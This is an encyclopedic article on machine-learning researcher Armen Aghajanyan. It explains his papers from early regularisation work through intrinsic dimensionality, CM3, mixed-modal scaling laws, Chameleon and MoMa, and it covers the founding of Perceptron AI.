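# Armen Aghajanyan: from multimodal research at Meta to co-founding Perceptron AI

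## Education, Microsoft and the first years at Facebook, to 2021

Armen Aghajanyan is a machine-learning researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of Perceptron AI, a company in Bellevue, Washington, that builds AI models for interpreting video and other data from the physical world. In 2016 he worked at Dimensional Mechanics, another Bellevue company, and by September 2018 he was at Microsoft. He joined Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, around the start of 2019. There he wrote first about how language models adapt to new tasks, and later about single models that handle several kinds of data, such as CM3 and Chameleon. He left in late 2024 to found Perceptron with Akshat Shrivastava, a Meta colleague. A bibliography lists at least 29 papers under his name between 2015 and 2024.

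It is unclear what degrees he holds or when he started at Microsoft. VentureBeat's account of how Perceptron began gives neither, and his 2016 papers list a company address but no university.

Nearly all of his work concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Model size usually means the number of parameters. A language model is a neural network that processes and predicts text as tokens, which are pieces of words. In models that also take images or sound, a token can represent a small part of an image or recording. Text, images and sound are each called a modality. Training usually begins with pretraining, a long run on broad data such as web text, followed by fine-tuning, a shorter run that adapts the model to one task, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. A model has open weights if its developer lets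 anyone download the trained parameters, whatever the licence.

### Papers before Facebook

Aghajanyan published three single-author papers in 2016 and 2017. One of them, *SoftTarget Regularization* (2016), deals with over-fitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Early in training, a network shown a German Shepherd also gives some probability to the Belgian Shepherd, and he thought this confusion held useful information about which classes resemble each other. His method keeps a running average of the network's past predictions and mixes it into the correct labels, so that the network retains this information as training continues. On a set of photographed house numbers, an ordinary network's test error (measured as loss) fell to 0.254 and then rose to 0.347 by the end of training. With SoftTarget, it fell to 0.244 and stayed there.

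Aghajanyan's *Charged Point Normalization* (2016), from the same month, is about saddle points, where the error surface is flat but not at a minimum, so training becomes very slow. He added a term that favors moving the parameters away from their own recent average, by analogy with two positive charges repelling each other. On a toy surface with one saddle, four of five standard training algorithms escaped within 120 steps with the term, while only one escaped in under 1,000 steps without it. The tests on real data measured only training error, and he listed the doubled memory use among the method's weaknesses.

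The third, Aghajanyan's *Convolution Aware Initialization* (2017), proposed better starting values for image networks. It reached 96.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, which he reported as a record for networks trained with only basic alterations of the images. The gain was tiny, since the same network with the usual starting values got 96.18%. On the harder CIFAR-100, his best result was about two points below the one the network's designers had published.

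In more ambitious work at Microsoft, *Towards Language Agnostic Universal Representations* (Aghajanyan, Song and Tiwary, 2018) tried to train a model on a task in one language and use it in another with no further examples. Each language had its own input and output layers, connected to a shared middle section. A second network, the critic, measured how far apart the languages were in that section, and training reduced the distance. The team then trained a sentiment classifier on English film reviews alone. It got 8% of English reviews wrong, 15.4% of Chinese ones and 17.3% of German ones. When the team stopped training the model to reduce the distance between languages, the English error hardly changed, but the Chinese and German errors rose to about half, no better than guessing. Training on several languages at once was therefore not enough to make the classifier work across them. Deciding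 whether one sentence follows from another, a harder task, transferred less well. The error rose from 12.25% in English to 21% on 400 examples that a native speaker had translated into Russian.

### Arrival at Facebook and the first papers with Luke Zettlemoyer

In a late 2024 post quoted by VentureBeat, Aghajanyan said he had spent nearly six years at Meta, so he probably joined around the start of 2019. His papers are consistent with that date, since the last one with a Microsoft address is from September 2018 and he was publishing from Facebook by August 2020. It is less clear which group he first worked in. His papers from August 2020 to January 2021 list only "Facebook" as the affiliation, so they do not show when he moved to FAIR, the company's fundamental AI research laboratory (founded as Facebook AI Research). VentureBeat says he and Shrivastava were both research scientists there.

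Luke Zettlemoyer, a professor at the University of Washington who also does research at Meta, co-wrote all of those papers. His earliest paper with Aghajanyan appears to be *Pre-training via Paraphrasing* (June 2020), with Mike Lewis as first author. Its model, MARGE, learns by retrieving documents on the same subject, often in other languages, and rebuilding a target document from them. Without training on translated pairs, it scored up to 35.8 BLEU when translating German into English, but only 12.6 for Japanese into English. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

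In August 2020, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues published *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*. A pretrained model's internal representations are useful for many tasks, but fine-tuning the model on one task can remove information useful for others. They called this representational collapse. Their remedy, R3F, adds a little random noise to the numerical form of the input and penalises the model if its prediction changes. To test it, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on film-review sentiment, froze it, and trained only a linear layer on top for each of six other language tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did worst on all six, and one of R3F's two variants did best. Earlier methods searched for the most damaging noise instead of drawing it at random, and so needed at least 50% more computation per training step than R3F.

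### Intrinsic dimensionality

Plain fine-tuning often works well on small datasets, even though a model with hundreds of millions of parameters could memorise a few thousand examples and learn nothing general from them. In December 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta proposed in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that a pretrained model needs very few new numbers to learn a task, however many parameters it has.

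They took their measure from a 2018 paper by Chunyuan Li and colleagues. Instead of adjusting all the parameters, one writes them as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(v)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the list of $D$ pretrained parameters, $v$ is a short list of $d$ numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random projection that turns the short list into one as long as the model. Training leaves $\theta_0$ and $P$ alone and changes only $v$. Since $v$ starts at zero, the model starts out exactly as pretraining left it. Each number in $v$ then shifts parameters throughout the model together, along a direction that chance picked and nobody fitted to the task. With $d = 200$, training can reach only combinations of 200 such directions, out of hundreds of millions.

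To find the intrinsic dimension, the team first fine-tuned the whole model and set a target of 90% of its score. For example, if full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%. They then repeated the training with short lists of $d$ numbers, doing 100 runs for each model and dataset with $d$ between 10 and 10,000. They took the smallest $d$ that reached the target and called it $d_{90}$. This is an upper limit, since a better projection than a random one might need fewer numbers.

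For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million parameters, storing an ordinary random matrix for $d = 1{,}000$ would take 1.42 terabytes, so the team used the Fastfood transform, a product of simple structured matrices that acts much like a random matrix and needs very little storage. They also tried a version that used a few of the $d$ numbers as scaling factors, one for each layer, so that training could change some layers more than others. This version never needed more numbers than the plain one and usually needed fewer.

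The best-known result is on MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing and has about 3,700 training pairs. RoBERTa-Large reached the 90% mark with 207 trainable numbers, or 322 without the layer scaling. At four bytes each, the 207 numbers take up 828 bytes. Anyone with those numbers, the pretrained model and the projection's random seed could rebuild the fine-tuned model. On QQP, a similar test that uses pairs of questions and has about 363,000 examples, RoBERTa-Large needed 774 trainable numbers to reach the 90% mark.

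The target is lower than it sounds, though. Full fine-tuning gets roughly 90% of MRPC pairs right, so the target was about 81%, and a program that always answers "same meaning" gets about two-thirds. Tuning 207 numbers closed most of the gap between two-thirds and 90%, but not the last nine points, which may be the hardest to gain.

Bigger models tended to need fewer numbers. The smaller BERT-Base, for instance, needed 1,608 on MRPC. The team measured $d_{90}$ across eight families of pretrained models and found the same trend on MRPC and other datasets. These models also differed in how they were trained, and training models of many sizes with the same recipe was too expensive. In a more controlled experiment, the team pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ on six tasks every 10,000 updates. It kept falling during pretraining, although the model had seen none of those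 tasks, and it stayed higher for the harder ones. They interpreted this as compression, meaning that the more a model has learned about language in general, the less has to be added to describe a particular task.

The paper's mathematical part connects this to generalization, meaning performance on new examples. A model that someone can rebuild exactly from a seed, the pretrained weights and $d$ numbers is a compressed object, and earlier theory already limited how badly compressed models can over-fit. Applied here, with $m$ training examples, it gives with high probability

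$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on training data} + O\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right)$$

The bound does not depend on the total parameter count $D$. For MRPC, $\sqrt{207/3700}$ is about 0.24, though this is only an illustration because the $O$ hides a constant. Replacing $d$ with all 355 million parameters would give about 310, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. The bound gives a reason why a huge model might generalize from few examples, but it covers only models trained through the short list $v$. Aghajanyan and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, in effect stays inside such a small space.

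### From random projections to LoRA

Six months later a team at Microsoft turned the idea into a tool. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, credited the 2018 and 2020 papers as their inspiration and made a related guess: if a task needs few numbers, then the change that fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix should be simple too. Their word for simple was low "intrinsic rank". LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a pretrained matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide:

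$$W = W_0 + BA$$

In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, such a matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million entries. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ together have 98,304 entries. Using this method on two kinds of matrix in each layer cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and accuracy matched or beat full fine-tuning on most of the tests. Users can also add $BA$ to $W_0$ after training, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

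LoRA learns both thin matrices, without random projection, and restricts each weight matrix separately instead of the model as a whole. Hu and colleagues developed the method, but Aghajanyan's paper gave them a reason to expect that small updates would be enough. *HEFT* (2025), a paper on this family of fine-tuning methods, counts LoRA among the most widely adopted. It also cites a 2024 analysis by Shuttleworth and colleagues, who found that LoRA's updates differ in structure from those of full fine-tuning. This finding is relevant to the question left open in 2020 because it suggests that a small update can match a full one on scores without being a compressed copy of it.

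Researchers still use the measure. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applies a version of it to models that write out their reasoning, counting the fewest LoRA parameters needed to reach a set accuracy. It finds that reasoning strategies with lower counts generalize better. Parameter counts have also fallen considerably. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training 13 parameters (26 bytes). This worked only with reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and gets a reward for good ones. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. The number of parameters a task needs therefore depends on the training method as well as the task and the model. The 2020 experiments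 could not have shown this because they all used supervised training.

### Muppet

In January 2021 Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and Zettlemoyer turned to changing the model before fine-tuning. *Muppet* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) added a stage called pre-finetuning, in which the pretrained model trains on about 50 labelled datasets at once, 4.8 million examples in all. Every training step mixed many tasks, and the team rescaled each task's error so that tasks with many possible answers did not dominate. They also used R3F to keep the training stable.

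Their main finding was that the extra stage could make a model worse with few tasks but helped with many. The change came somewhere above 15 tasks, after which results improved roughly in line with the number of tasks, up to the largest number the team could test. The gains were largest where labelled data was scarce. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence implies another, RoBERTa-Base went from 78.7% to 87.8%. Not every score rose, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. BART, a model built for generating text, dropped from 84.1% to 75.9% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about what happens next.

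## Models that handle text, images and speech together, 2021 to 2023

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, and developers normally discard the HTML, the markup that labels a page's title, lists, links and pictures. In *HTLM*, Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021) kept this markup, arguing that it often provides labels that people would otherwise have to write. For instance, a page's title is frequently a good summary of the page, so a model that learns to fill in missing titles also learns something about summarising.

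Raw pages consist mostly of scripts and styling, so the team wrote rules that removed 94% of the characters on average and kept the basic structure. The rules left 23 terabytes of the January 2021 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team then used these simplified pages to train BART-Large, a 400-million-parameter model that learns by restoring missing pieces of text. To get a summary, a user puts an article in the body of a web page and has the model fill in the blank title. A number next to the blank sets the summary's rough length.

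On Gigaword, a set of news headlines, HTLM scored 31.6 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. PEGASUS, which was pretrained specifically for summarisation, scored 23.4. Neither model had been fine-tuned for the task, though the HTLM team used up to 50 examples to choose its page template. On summaries of Reddit posts, HTLM scored only about one point higher than PEGASUS.

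### CM3: pictures as part of the page

An HTML image tag holds the address of a picture file and often a short description of the picture. HTLM's rules dropped these tags. In *CM3*, Aghajanyan, Huang and colleagues (2022) kept them and replaced the address with the picture itself, written as tokens. They described the work as an extension of HTLM. Aghajanyan was first author and Zettlemoyer last.

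The tokens came from an image tokenizer, a separate network trained beforehand. It divides a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a 16-by-16 grid, converts each cell into a list of numbers, and finds the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The entry's index is the token. This reduces a picture from 196,608 colour values to 256 tokens, which a decoder can turn back into a picture with some loss of detail. Lettering on a bus or a station sign came out blurred, and the team traced most of CM3's captioning mistakes to this loss.

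CM3 also needed a new training objective. An ordinary language model predicts every token from left to right, but sees only what came before. A masked model such as BERT fills in blanks and sees the text on both sides, but its training usually predicts only about 15% of the tokens. The team's compromise, causal masking, cuts a few long spans out of a document, marks the gaps and moves the spans to the end. Take the sentence "The cat slept on the warm roof." With "on the warm" cut out, and GAP standing for the marker, it becomes:

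> The cat slept GAP roof. GAP on the warm

The model still reads from left to right and predicts each word in turn. But when it writes "on the warm", it has already processed "roof", which an ordinary left-to-right model would not have. Its predictions of the markers don't count in training, because the markers' positions are random. Most documents had one gap, and none had more than 16. After training, a user can put a marker wherever something is missing, repeat the marker at the end, and have the model write the missing piece.

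That piece can be text, a whole picture or part of one. In the markup, a picture's description comes before the picture, so the model can draw from a description by reading from left to right. If the description is replaced with a gap, the same model can write a caption for the picture.

The training data came to 843 gigabytes, or 223 billion tokens, from English Wikipedia and part of Common Crawl's news collection, and included 25 million different images. The team decided against processing all of Common Crawl, citing "severe ethical concerns". Abeba Birhane and colleagues had shown in 2021 that image-and-text datasets built from Common Crawl contained explicit images and text depicting rape, pornography and ethnic slurs. The narrower choice may also have reduced gender bias. In tests, the larger CM3 model showed two statistically significant associations, against five and six for two earlier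 image-text models. The smaller CM3 model showed none, but the team thought this might be because it had learned too little.

The two main models had 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The team judged the models' pictures by FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. On captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 29.56. DALL-E, OpenAI's 2021 image generator, scored about 28 after training on roughly ten times as many images. GLIDE had done much better than both, scoring 12.24 with diffusion, a method that builds a picture by removing noise step by step.

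CM3's results on text were stronger. Wikipedia's markup includes the target page of each link, so it shows that "Memphis" in a sentence about Egyptian kings means Memphis, Egypt. On six tests of matching names to the right page, the larger model averaged 79.0 without fine-tuning and 89.8 with it, one point above the previous best.

### InCoder

Causal masking also suits programming, since people mostly edit code rather than write it from top to bottom. In *InCoder* (2022), Daniel Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues used it to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 159 gigabytes of openly licensed code and 57 gigabytes from the question site Stack Overflow. Fried and Aghajanyan were equal first authors.

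In one experiment, the researchers deleted a line from working Python functions, had InCoder replace it, and ran the functions' tests. Given the code on both sides of the gap, InCoder produced functions that passed 69.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% when given only the code above it. A version of OpenAI's Codex reached 63.0%, although Codex was better at writing code from left to right. Learning to fill gaps did not seem to make InCoder much worse at writing whole programs, which it did about as well as a similar model trained only to write from left to right.

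### Scaling laws for mixed modalities

CM3 showed that one model could learn text and images together, but not whether the two helped each other or competed for the same parameters. In January 2023, Aghajanyan, Lili Yu and colleagues tried to answer this with a formula in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They ran over 250 experiments in two months on 768 GPUs, using models with 8 million to 30 billion parameters and 5 billion to 100 billion training tokens. Aghajanyan and Yu were equal first authors.

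They covered seven modalities: text, code, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, and molecules written as strings of symbols. Two datasets counted as different modalities if a model trained on one had more than three times as high a perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts, on the other. By this test, code is a separate modality from text. For speech, a network called HuBERT assigned one of 2,000 codes to each fiftieth of a second of audio.

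A scaling law predicts a model's loss, the error that training reduces, from its size and its data. For a single modality $j$ the team used a form that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

$$L(N, D_j) = E_j + A_j N^{-\alpha_j} + B_j D_j^{-\beta_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D_j$ the number of training tokens. $E_j$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and the other constants come from fitting the curve to actual training runs. For two modalities $i$ and $j$, each supplying half of the tokens, the law becomes

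$$L(N, D_i, D_j) = \frac{L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)}{2} - C_{i,j} + A_{i,j} N^{-\alpha_{i,j}} + B_{i,j} D^{-\beta_{i,j}}$$

where $D = D_i + D_j$ is the total data. The first term is the average loss of two separate models, one for each modality. The law then subtracts $C_{i,j}$, the most that the two modalities can gain from each other, and adds one penalty for limited size and another for limited data. The comparison is demanding, because each separate model has $N$ parameters to itself while the joint model has $N$ for both.

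If the two penalties together exceed $C_{i,j}$, the joint model does worse than the separate ones, and the modalities are in competition. If $C_{i,j}$ is larger, the modalities are in synergy. The competition barrier is the point where the two penalties add up to $C_{i,j}$.

Because the penalties shrink as models and datasets grow while $C_{i,j}$ stays fixed, the law implies that any pair with a positive $C_{i,j}$ will eventually cross the barrier. A bigger model alone may not be enough, since it doesn't reduce the data penalty.

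The team fitted the law to seven pairs, using models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and then looked for the point on the barrier for speech and text that required the least training compute. A common estimate of training compute is $6ND$ arithmetic operations for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. The minimum came at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens, or about $7.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. To test this prediction, they trained models with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, slightly past that point. The model trained on both speech and text did better than the average of the two trained on speech alone and text alone, so it had crossed the barrier.

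This was a real prediction, made from models less than a quarter of the size. But it was tested on only one pair of modalities, with one joint run at the larger size, and an improvement in the average does not show that both modalities improved.

Competition between modalities also appeared during training. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on one modality could stop improving for long stretches. When a 2.7-billion-parameter model was trained on speech and text, its speech loss stayed flat for about 15,000 steps. Larger models had fewer of these pauses.

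To assess training stability, the team counted gradient spikes, which are sudden jumps in the size of the corrections that training makes to the parameters and can be a sign that a run is in trouble. The number of spikes rose with $\log(N)/\alpha_{i,j}$. A low $\alpha_{i,j}$ means that competition fades slowly as the model grows, so pairs that competed more also trained less steadily. Spikes also increased with model size, so larger models reduced competition but trained less steadily. These are correlations, and the paper does not establish that competition causes the spikes.

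### Later tests of the law

Later work supports the idea that modalities interact differently at different model sizes, but complicates the formula. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) compared early fusion, which feeds all modalities into one shared model from the start, with late fusion, which first processes images in a separate network. Early fusion did better in small models and about equally well in large ones. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) finds that simple tasks tend to help across modalities while complex ones compete for capacity, and that sharing some layers and separating others changes this balance. If so, $C_{i,j}$ depends on the tasks and the architecture as well as on the pair of modalities.

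In October 2026, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, including Zettlemoyer, published the most direct successor to the 2023 law, *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*. They fitted a law for text, vision and audio to 268 runs. The 2023 law has one interaction for each pair of modalities, but theirs measures the effect in each direction, and the two can differ a great deal. Vision interfered strongly with audio, while audio had no reliable effect on vision or text. Text and vision hurt each other about equally. They estimated that adding 100 billion vision tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens. Much of the damage to vision came from image generation. When they fitted image understanding separately, text helped it.

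Their formula has no equivalent of $C_{i,j}$. With the values they found, interference between text and vision fades with scale but never becomes a gain, so that pair has no barrier to cross. This conflicts with the 2023 law but is not decisive evidence against it, because their largest model had 12.6 billion parameters, less than half the size at which speech and text had crossed the barrier, and all their models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

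The 2023 law does not account for how much of the data is paired, with both modalities present in the same example. Ma and Narayanan (2026) studied this in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, keeping the total amount of each modality fixed and varying only the pairing. One task used pictures of digits and recordings of spoken digits, and part of the answer was the last digit of their sum. Neither the picture nor the recording alone gives any clue to that digit. Unpaired examples never helped with that digit, however many there were, and paired examples helped only once there were about 2,900 of them.

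They agree with Aghajanyan and colleagues that combining modalities can bring gains that appear only past a threshold, but disagree that a single constant can describe those gains. They extended the 2023 law with a term for pairing, fitted it to runs with less than half the data paired, and used it to predict fully paired runs. Its predictions were off by 10.4% on average, the best result among the published laws they adapted. The best of their own 16 variants was off by 3.2%. Most of that improvement came from adding the threshold and giving unpaired data less weight when pairs are scarce. Without these additions, their basic law was off by 9.9%, hardly better than the extended 2023 law.

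The two papers also use "synergy" differently. For Ma and Narayanan, it is information available only from both modalities together. In the 2023 paper, it is a lower average loss, which the speech-and-text model achieved with unlabelled recordings and text that were not paired. Ma and Narayanan's results suggest that a law fitted to one dataset may fail on another with a different share of pairs. These results do not overturn the 2023 result, because Ma and Narayanan tested only classification, with models of up to 210 million parameters, and left generative pretraining to future work.

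### CM3Leon

*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Modeling* (Yasunaga, Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2022) extended CM3 with retrieval. A model normally has to store all its information in its parameters, including what the Eiffel Tower looks like. Here, a separate program searched a collection of captioned images for ones relevant to the request and added them to the model's input. A 2.7-billion-parameter CM3 model with retrieval reached an FID of 15.7, compared with 29.5 for the same design without it. Both had the same training data and computation, and the search collection was that same data, so the gain did not come from extra information.

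Yu, Shi and colleagues scaled this up as CM3Leon in *Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models* (2023). The name is pronounced "Chameleon", which Meta used again for a different model in 2024. The largest version of CM3Leon had 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, with retrieved examples included throughout pretraining. Licensing all the training images from the stock-photo company Shutterstock avoided the ownership disputes that surrounded web-scraped pictures.

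The gap marker from causal masking turned out to have another use. For each image token, CM3Leon makes two sets of scores over the possible tokens, one with the caption and one with the marker in its place. It then combines them:

$$s = s_{\text{gap}} + a\,(s_{\text{caption}} - s_{\text{gap}})$$

The difference in brackets is the caption's contribution, and setting $a$ above 1 amplifies it, which makes the picture match the text more closely. Other models needed extra fine-tuning to use this technique, but CM3Leon didn't because it had already learned to handle gaps in its input.

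With two retrieved examples per request, CM3Leon scored an FID of 4.88, a record at the time, using a fifth of the training compute of comparable methods. Google's 20-billion-parameter Parti had scored 7.23 without retrieval. Without retrieved examples, CM3Leon scored 10.82, worse than Parti. The team also generated eight pictures for each caption and used another model to select the best. CM3Leon was slow, taking 11.8 seconds to generate a small picture, compared with half a second for Muse, which predicts many image tokens at once.

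After pretraining CM3Leon, the team fine-tuned it on many tasks written as requests, a step called instruction tuning. The tasks included editing a picture as told, drawing a figure in a given pose, and answering questions about an image. CM3Leon was trained on only about 3 billion tokens of text, against 100 billion for DeepMind's Flamingo. It scored 37.6% on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, while the 9-billion-parameter Flamingo scored 28.8%. On OK-VQA, where the questions need outside knowledge, CM3Leon scored 23.8% and Flamingo 44.7%.

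The paper lists Aghajanyan last but marks him as one of four joint first authors, with Yu, Bowen Shi and Ramakanth Pasunuru, and gives his address as the contact. The project drew heavily on his earlier work. Its training objective was a slightly modified version of CM3's, and the team took its main training settings, including the learning rate and batch size, from the 2023 scaling-law experiments.

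## Chameleon, MoMa and the departure from Meta, 2024

In May 2024 Meta published a paper on Chameleon, a family of models that read and write text and pictures in any order. For example, someone planning a trip could ask for an itinerary and get paragraphs with pictures between them. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang et al., 2024) describes Chameleon as an extension of CM3Leon, this time mixed-modal from the beginning and trained on images, text and code together.

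Chameleon has a single vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, of which 8,192 represent pieces of images. Its image tokenizer turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens, so each token covers a 16-by-16-pixel square, as in CM3. CM3Leon used smaller squares of 8 by 8 pixels. One network predicts the next token, whether it belongs to text or an image.

RTTNews reported that the training data came to 4.4 trillion tokens and that training the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions took more than 5 million GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. A later Meta paper gives a figure of about 10 trillion tokens. The two figures would agree if training went through the data a little more than twice.

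### One model or several joined together

Most developers who want a language model to accept pictures attach an image encoder to a model that has already been trained, which is a form of late fusion. MiniGPT-4, from 2023, is a simple example. It combined an existing encoder, which converts a picture into lists of numbers, with an existing language model called Vicuna. Its developers trained only a linear layer between the two, to convert the encoder's numbers into the form in which Vicuna receives words. According to Bordes and colleagues, the longer of two training rounds used about 5 million captioned pictures and ran on four A100 GPUs for around ten hours. That is about 40 GPU-hours, compared with 5 million GPU-hours for Chameleon, but it excludes the computing time other teams had already used to train the encoder and Vicuna.

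MiniGPT-4 generates only text. Its successor, MiniGPT-5, also generates images, but it needs a third pretrained network, Stable Diffusion, to do so. In Chameleon, the layers that process text are also trained from the first step to process and generate images.

Meta (2024) said that using tokens for everything made the model "easier to design, maintain, and scale". But Bordes and colleagues report serious stability problems in training once all the modalities shared one network. This fits the 2023 scaling-law experiments, in which pairs of modalities that competed more also had more gradient spikes.

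One of the team's remedies was query-key normalization. It changes attention, the step that sets how much each token draws on the others. For every token, the network computes two lists of $d$ numbers, a query $q$ and a key $k$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Suppose there are two tokens, and the expressions inside the exponentials are 1 and 2. The weights are then 27% and 73%. If the queries and keys grow during training until those values are 10 and 20, the second token gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The first token then has almost no influence, and small changes to the parameters can have abrupt effects. Query-key normalization limits how large these values can grow by rescaling the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them.

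The team also moved the layer norms, which rescale the numbers passed between parts of the network. Bordes and colleagues do not trace the instability to a single cause, but both fixes control the size of the network's internal values, so runaway growth in those values was probably part of the problem.

The Tom's Guide article *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* reported that, in Meta's human evaluations, Chameleon matched or beat two commercial models, Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V, when the request or the answer mixed text and images. The evaluations left out infographics and charts, which often depend on the kind of small lettering that CM3's tokenizer had blurred.

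### Aghajanyan's role

Meta asks researchers to cite the Chameleon paper under the group name Chameleon Team, so the citation does not show who led the work. Tom's Guide called Aghajanyan "one of the people who worked on the project". Shrivastava also worked on it.

Their own company later gave a stronger description. Perceptron's *Isaac 0.1*, the download page for a 2025 model, says the company was founded by "the team behind Meta's Chameleon multimodal models". This is the company's account of its own origins, and it does not identify Aghajanyan as the founder or leader of Chameleon. His role in the related projects CM3Leon and MoMa is clearer, since he was a joint first author of both.

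### What Meta released

On 18 June 2024 Meta released what it called key components of the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter Chameleon models under a research-only licence. Meta had tuned these versions for safety, and they accept text and images together but produce only text. It withheld the image-generating model, saying that it had taken steps to develop the models responsibly but "we recognize that risks remain". The announcement does not name those risks. Meta hoped that outside researchers would use the released models to design ways of detecting and reducing them.

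Given the licence, "open weights" describes the release more accurately than "open source", the term in Tom's Guide's headline. The released version also could not generate images, an ability that was half of what set Chameleon apart from a language model with an image encoder attached.

Aghajanyan seems to have made no public comment on the decision to withhold image generation. Tom's Guide quotes a remark he made on X in May, before the release. He wrote that the models "were done training 5 months ago", which puts the end of training around December 2023, and that the team had "progressed significantly since then".

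### MoMa

Training larger versions of Chameleon would have been very expensive. Two months after the Chameleon paper, *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cheaper way to train such models. Xi Victoria Lin, Shrivastava and Aghajanyan were joint first authors, and Zettlemoyer was also on the team.

Each layer of Chameleon has an attention step, where tokens exchange information, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that block with several expert blocks and sends each token to only some of them, so the model can have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Any expert can receive any token in an ordinary mixture of experts, but MoMa splits the experts by modality because text and image tokens differ in how much information they carry and how much they repeat. The main version has four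 experts for text and four for images.

A token goes through two stages of routing. A fixed rule first sends it to the group for its modality. Within the group, a small learned router then gives the token a score between 0 and 1 for each expert. The experts choose the tokens, not the other way round: each of the four text experts takes the quarter of the text tokens in the batch that score highest for it. This keeps all the experts equally busy, but a token may end up with several experts or none. For a token $x$, the output is

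$$y = \sum_j g_j(x)\,\text{FFN}_j(x)$$

where the sum covers the experts in the token's own group, $\text{FFN}_j$ is the $j$-th expert, and $g_j(x)$ is the token's score if that expert chose it and zero otherwise. Text and images still influence each other, because they share the attention step.

The team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter dense model, meaning one without experts, on a trillion tokens, then measured how much less compute each alternative needed to reach the same training loss. All the models did about the same arithmetic per token. The last version in the table adds mixture-of-depths, in which every other layer processes only a quarter of the tokens and the rest skip that layer.

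| Model | Compute saving, overall | Text | Images | Training speed against dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture, 8 shared experts | 3.0× | 3.0× | 2.8× | −9% |
| MoMa, 4 text and 4 image experts | 3.7× | 2.6× | 5.2× | −17% |
| MoMa with mixture-of-depths | 4.2× | 3.4× | 5.3× | −31% |

MoMa's advantage over an ordinary mixture of experts comes entirely from images. On text it saves less compute than the ordinary mixture, probably because each text token has only four experts available instead of eight. A simpler version, with one expert for each modality and no learned routing, nearly matched the ordinary mixture on images but was well behind it on text. So most of the benefit for images came from giving them separate parameters.

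The savings are in computation, not training time. Routing slows training, and the speeds in the table come from smaller models, matched to a dense one with 435 million parameters. If the slowdowns are similar at the larger size, MoMa would reach the dense model's loss about 3.1 times as fast, and the ordinary mixture-of-experts model about 2.7 times as fast. Adding mixture-of-depths would reduce MoMa's speedup to about 2.9 times, even though the combination saves more computation.

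The team made training still more efficient by starting with one expert per modality, training for 10,000 steps, and then copying each expert to make the full set. The routers could then start learning on a partly trained network, since an untrained one provides little useful information for routing. In a test on the version with mixture-of-depths, this made training 1.2 times as efficient. Copying the experts after 20,000 steps gave a slightly smaller gain.

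### Limits at inference

When experts choose tokens from a whole batch, whether an expert chooses a given token depends on the scores of the others. This is a problem when the model generates output, because later tokens don't exist yet. After the main training, Lin and colleagues therefore trained small auxiliary routers to predict, from one token alone, whether an expert would have chosen it.

With these routers, MoMa kept its advantage on documents that mix text and images. On held-out web pages, its perplexity was 39.0, compared with 40.4 for the ordinary mixture and 44.6 for the dense model. The ordinary mixture was better at predicting captions from pictures. It also averaged slightly higher on eight text-only tests of common sense, scoring 54.8%, compared with 54.2% for MoMa and 52.4% for the dense model.

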